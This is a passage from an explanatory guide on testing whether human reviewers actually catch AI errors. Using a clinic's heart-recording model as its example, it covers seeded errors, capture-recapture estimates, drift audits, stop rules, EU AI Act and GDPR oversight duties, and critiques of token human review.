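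Agreement between two AI models can be weaker still. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Some of these shared errors can be found without reference answers. The researchers paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72", and asked about each one separately. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error.

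A clinic could ask its AI checkers whether a heart recording is normal and, in a separate session, whether it is abnormal. This would reveal contradictions, but it would miss cases where two models consistently call a diseased heart normal. To find those cases, someone has to take a random sample of the recordings on which all the reviewers agreed and get a reference answer for each.

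## Measuring whether the review works and acting on it

A clinic can decide which outputs people see and who settles disagreements, and still not know whether its cardiologists catch errors. Many organisations don't know whether their reviewers catch errors either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 AI agent systems in use relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

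### What an approval log leaves out

Most review software logs approvals and overrides. Suppose the log shows that the cardiologists overturned 20 of last month's 1,000 labels. Very different situations could produce that figure:

| Situation | Wrong labels before review | Errors caught | Correct labels overturned | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
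| Poor model, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good model, confused reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The override rate is 2% in every row. A higher rate would be just as hard to interpret, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates alongside the reasons for each correction, the time spent and a review of individual cases. It also urges caution in interpreting complaints, because people may stay silent when they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences.

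*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a blunter test, under which an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The test is fair only if the operator has seen enough cases. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and a cardiologist catches 60% of its errors without raising false alarms, she has a 30% chance of overturning nothing in 100 labels. In 500 labels the chance is 0.2%, so if she has still overturned nothing, the clinic should check how she is reviewing them.

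An approval does not prove that a person made the judgement. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

An approval step may also record a click without giving the reviewer any control over the action that follows, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. To test this, the clinic can reject one of the agent's bookings and trace it through the software to make sure that it does not reach the calendar by another route. It can also edit a booking after approval and check that the software asks for approval again. The book reports that its author's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind.

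### What to record

The clinic needs five facts about each reviewed output:

| Record | What the clinic can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's first judgement, made before she sees the label | How accurate she is unaided, and whether she gives up correct readings |
| The AI's output and the version of the model | How often the model is wrong, and whether an update changed that |
| The final decision, with a reason for any change | What the review altered |
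| The time taken | Whether she could have read the trace at all |
| The later outcome, such as a follow-up scan | Whether she and the model were both wrong |

Reviewers' reasons for their changes are most useful when the reviewers sort them. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a format for recording work shared between people and AI agents, in which a reviewer marks whether her change kept the agent's underlying decision. In the paper's example, an agent drafts explanations of insurance decisions. If reviewers keep rewording the drafts on one policy clause, the template may be unclear. If they keep reversing the decision, the policy may be ambiguous or the agent may lack information about the claim.

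Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. A cardiologist who approves 60 traces in five minutes has not read them, but one who takes an hour may have spent much of it on something else. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studied people supervising a coding agent, separates how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. Logs of clicks and minutes measure only the visible activity. In a controlled experiment cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

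Outcomes are the best evidence of shared errors, but they arrive late, and patients labelled "normal" seldom have the follow-up scan that would reveal a mistake.

### Seeded errors

A clinic can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. For example, it could take 50 old recordings whose correct labels are well established, give each a wrong label, and mix them into the ordinary queue over several months. If the cardiologists correct 30, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%.

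That is enough to reject a supplier's claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to rank the staff. Each of the five cardiologists sees only ten seeded errors, so if one of them catches six, the interval for her catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. The clinic would need nearly 400 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the group's catch rate from 60% to 50%.

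The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose the cardiologists corrected 12 real errors in the same months, each confirmed by a second reader. If they caught real errors at the same 60% rate, there were 20 in all and 8 reached patients' files. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the number missed could be from 5 to 14.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistic the seeded errors are. The experts in the *EduPanel* study noticed large planted errors nearly twice as often as smaller ones, so a clinic could raise or lower its catch rate by choosing easier or harder mistakes. The best errors to seed are the model's own past errors, provided they come from random audits. Errors that reviewers noticed in ordinary work are unsuitable because reviewers have already shown they can catch them. The clinic should also report the catch rate for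 each type of error separately, since a missed dangerous rhythm is much more serious than a slightly wrong heart rate.

Seeding too many errors changes the behaviour the clinic is trying to measure, because reviewers who come across errors more often tend to look harder. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, adding 50 wrongly labelled recordings to 1,000 others raises the share of wrong labels to 6.7%. Adding the same 50 to 10,000 raises it only to 2.5%.

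Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was artificial and inspects the real image again. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message showing what she missed. The software records the result, and passengers don't have to open their bags because of artificial threats.

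Two features are worth copying: each artificial threat disappears before anyone acts on it, and the screener learns straight away how she did. The weaknesses carry over too. A screener who works with a small library of pictures will come to recognise them, and the edges of an inserted image can give it away. Reviewers at a clinic that reuses 50 memorable traces will come to recognise those as well. Adding test images in breast screening had disappointing results, so the clinic should not expect the exercise to improve detection by itself.

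Staff should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which recordings contain them or when they will appear. It would be hard to keep the programme secret once a cardiologist recognised an old patient's trace, and she might reasonably resent the secrecy. Disclosure may make staff somewhat more careful, so the measured rate applies to review under a known testing programme. This is fine if the programme is permanent, but not if the clinic tests for a month and then assumes that the rate will last. The clinic should also promise not to discipline anyone over a handful of misses, since the intervals for individuals would be too wide to justify it anyway.

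The greatest danger is that a seeded error reaches a patient. Old recordings reduce the risk because no current treatment depends on them, but a wrong label could still enter the patient's file. The software should show the false label only on the review screen and keep every seeded case out of patient files, the booking system and the data used to retrain the model. Someone should count the seeded cases in and out each day. If 50 went in and only 49 came out, the clinic should stop seeding until it finds the missing one. For an agent that can act, it is safest to seed errors in a copy of the system with no connection to real patients.

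### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture can estimate how many errors a review missed without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers independently search the same batch of AI outputs. One finds 30 errors and the other 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40:

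**estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40**

Together the two found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, and with counts this small it could be as high as 45.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things. If the batch also contained 20 errors too faint for either reviewer to see, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, although 24 errors remained. In Song's test of two AI reviewers, described earlier, one found 56 planted errors and the other 64, with 35 in common. This gives an estimate of 102 errors, but Song had planted 150. The estimate implies that 17 errors remained, when the actual number was 65.

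Other departures push the estimate up. If two reviewers divide the work, so that one looks for rhythm problems and the other for faulty electrodes, they will share few findings and the estimate of what they missed will be too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two people seldom raise the same one. If 5 of the first reviewer's 30 findings and 5 of the second's 24 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 40 to (25 × 19) / 18, or about 26, all of which the reviewers would already have found. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before calculating the estimate. After that, the clinic should treat the result as a likely minimum. It can help the clinic decide that a batch needs another search, but it is poor evidence that no problems remain.

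### Detecting a change in the model

A single measurement soon becomes outdated. The supplier may update the model, the clinic may buy another recorder, and the cardiologists may grow tired of the task. Three repeated tests help to tell these apart:

| What has changed | Fixed test cases | Random audit of the model | Seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Some labels differ from last time | Error rate may move | Catch rate stays about the same |
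| The patients or equipment | Labels stay the same | Error rate may move | Catch rate stays about the same |
| The reviewers | Labels stay the same | Error rate stays the same | Catch rate moves |

Every month, the clinic runs the same set of recordings, called fixed test cases, through the model. A heart model that always gives the same recording the same label should produce identical results each time, so any difference means the model has been updated. The clinic cannot use fixed cases to detect a change in its patients, because the recordings stay the same.

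The random audit can detect a rise in the model's error rate. Suppose the clinic has readers label 300 random recordings each quarter without seeing the model's answers. At an error rate of 2%, the audit should find about 6 errors. If the clinic sets the alarm at 12 or more, false alarms will occur in about 1 of every 50 quarters. If the error rate rose to 5%, the chance of an alarm in any given quarter would be about 80%, but at 3% it would be only about 20%. The clinic should therefore also combine results from successive quarters to detect small increases.

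The readers can be wrong too. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of oversight in clinical AI, several annotators judge each of 150 sampled events. A senior physician then reviews the events on which they differ widely or cannot decide, plus a random 10% of the rest. The random sample gives the audit a chance of finding mistakes on which all the annotators agreed. The study never counts "cannot determine" as a safe result, which is a good rule for clinics too.

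The overall error rate can stay the same while the rate for one group rises sharply. Suppose 80% of recordings come from an old recorder, where the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, and 20% come from a new one, where it rises from 2% to 6%. The overall rate is still 2%. An audit of 300 recordings would include about 60 from the new recorder and find three or four errors among them, too few to be sure that the rate had risen. The clinic has to draw extra recordings from the groups it is worried about, then weight the results to recover the overall rate.

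An update can also change how much review a model needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A new version with the same accuracy may therefore need a new review threshold.

### Detecting a change in the reviewers

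Fatigue should lower reviewers' catch rate as the shift goes on. To detect this, the clinic places seeded errors at random points in the day and compares the catch rate in the first hour with that in the last. The clinic will need results from many shifts, but the remedy is simple, since managers can shorten sessions.

A catch rate that falls over months could reflect a drift in standards or a loss of skill. Suppose it falls from 60% to 45%. If the false alarm rate also falls, from 5% to 2%, then sensitivity (the d′ introduced earlier) is still about 1.9. The cardiologists can tell right labels from wrong ones as well as before, but now want stronger evidence before they intervene. They may need to discuss some borderline cases and agree on a common threshold again. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, sensitivity has fallen to about 1.5, and discussing thresholds will not restore it.

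It is an old worry that people may lose skill at a task they no longer practise. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament opinion from when it was considering AI legislation, which warned that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills.

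The most direct recent evidence in medicine is the Polish study mentioned earlier, in which endoscopists' unaided detection of adenomas fell by 6 percentage points after their centres introduced AI. The study had no control group, but it shows how easily a clinic could overlook such a drop. A clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations from before it introduced AI, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. A single doctor would take years to do that many, and a clinic that uses AI for every patient would have none from after the introduction.

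*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without AI and regular measurement of the unaided catch rate. The random audit can provide both, because its readers don't see the model's label. If the clinic rotates the audit among all five cardiologists, each of them gets practice and the clinic has a record of how each reads unaided. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough.

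### When to retrain, narrow or stop

Measurements are of little use if nobody has decided what to do about a bad one. A clinic should set its triggers before the results arrive, when no one yet has a reason to argue that 13 errors are really not so many. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, tie both the intensity of monitoring and the triggers for a new validation to the risk of the use. For the heart model, the triggers might be:

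| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The quarterly audit finds 12 or more errors in 300 | Audit another 300 within two weeks, and ask the supplier to retrain the model if the rise is real |
| The error rate is too high for one recorder or group of patients | Stop using the model for that group and have cardiologists read those traces |
| Reviewers' sensitivity falls | Give them unaided practice with feedback, and reduce their workload |
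| The model's error rate drops below the reviewers' break-even point, after weighting errors by harm | Stop reviewing every label, and keep the audits |
| The model misses a dangerous rhythm that it detected in validation | Suspend it until someone has found the cause |

The numbers are examples, and each clinic has to set its own according to the harm an error could do. Where an error could kill, it makes sense to suspend the model on weak evidence and investigate afterwards. A clinic can do that only if it has kept enough cardiologists, in good enough practice, to read the traces without the model.

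Someone also needs the authority to act. According to the EDPS, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the clinic, a named person should be able to suspend the model without first asking the manager whose waiting-time target depends on it.

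Reviewers' good intentions will not make up for a missing stop rule. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If the clinic rewards speed, its cardiologists will probably put speed ahead of careful review.

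### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

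These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in 2026, they begin on these dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some in education and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the relevant date | 2 August 2030 |

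Other systems already in use come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The heart model would normally fall in the second row. For products of this kind, the Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which ones. Separately, the clinic must already take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the amended text does not require it to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

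Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that naming it will achieve much. Providers must make reviewers aware of the bias, but it arises in the deployer's workplace, with its particular screens, targets and workloads. Deployers have a different duty under Article 26, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The bias will also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

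A record of first judgements would ease the second problem by showing when a reviewer dropped her own answer in favour of the machine's. But Article 14 does not require one, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards are late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management, and the others as still in development.

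Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter and permit such decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law.

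Adding a token reviewer does not take a decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case described earlier, the court looked at how heavily the lender relied on the score. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who made the final decisions but often followed an algorithm's assessment of whether a suspect would reoffend. Without offering a legal interpretation, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. A clinic can more easily show that a person really decides if it keeps evidence of how its reviewers change decisions.

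The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including a restructuring of Article 22. A draft circulated among member states in early 2026 appears to have dropped that restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks cannot start until the Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

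### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

The legal scholar Ben Green has argued that rules of this kind can do harm. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, in 2022 he compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require of them. His larger objection is that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject, point to the official who signs off each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

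According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. Many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

One reply is that oversight rules can be made testable. A regulator could require the agency to show, before it adopts a system and regularly afterwards, that its reviewers catch a stated share of seeded errors without overturning too many correct outputs. Burugupalli and colleagues assess a system's risk before taking any human review into account, and then validate the review as one of the controls. An agency that follows this order cannot use the reviewer to make a dangerous system look safe. Green similarly wants agencies to produce evidence that both the algorithm and the oversight work,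 and then to submit the plan to democratic review.

There is still little evidence on which to base such a rule. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in systems built on language models, notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have used simulated conditions. Requiring reviewers to be tested on the job would at least produce better data.

But testing cannot fully answer Green's objection, because a catch rate measures the share of errors that reviewers find, not whether the system's purpose and rules are justified. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, and the debts it calculated this way had no legal basis. Staff who checked every notice against the averaged figure could have caught every arithmetical error and still sent unlawful demands.
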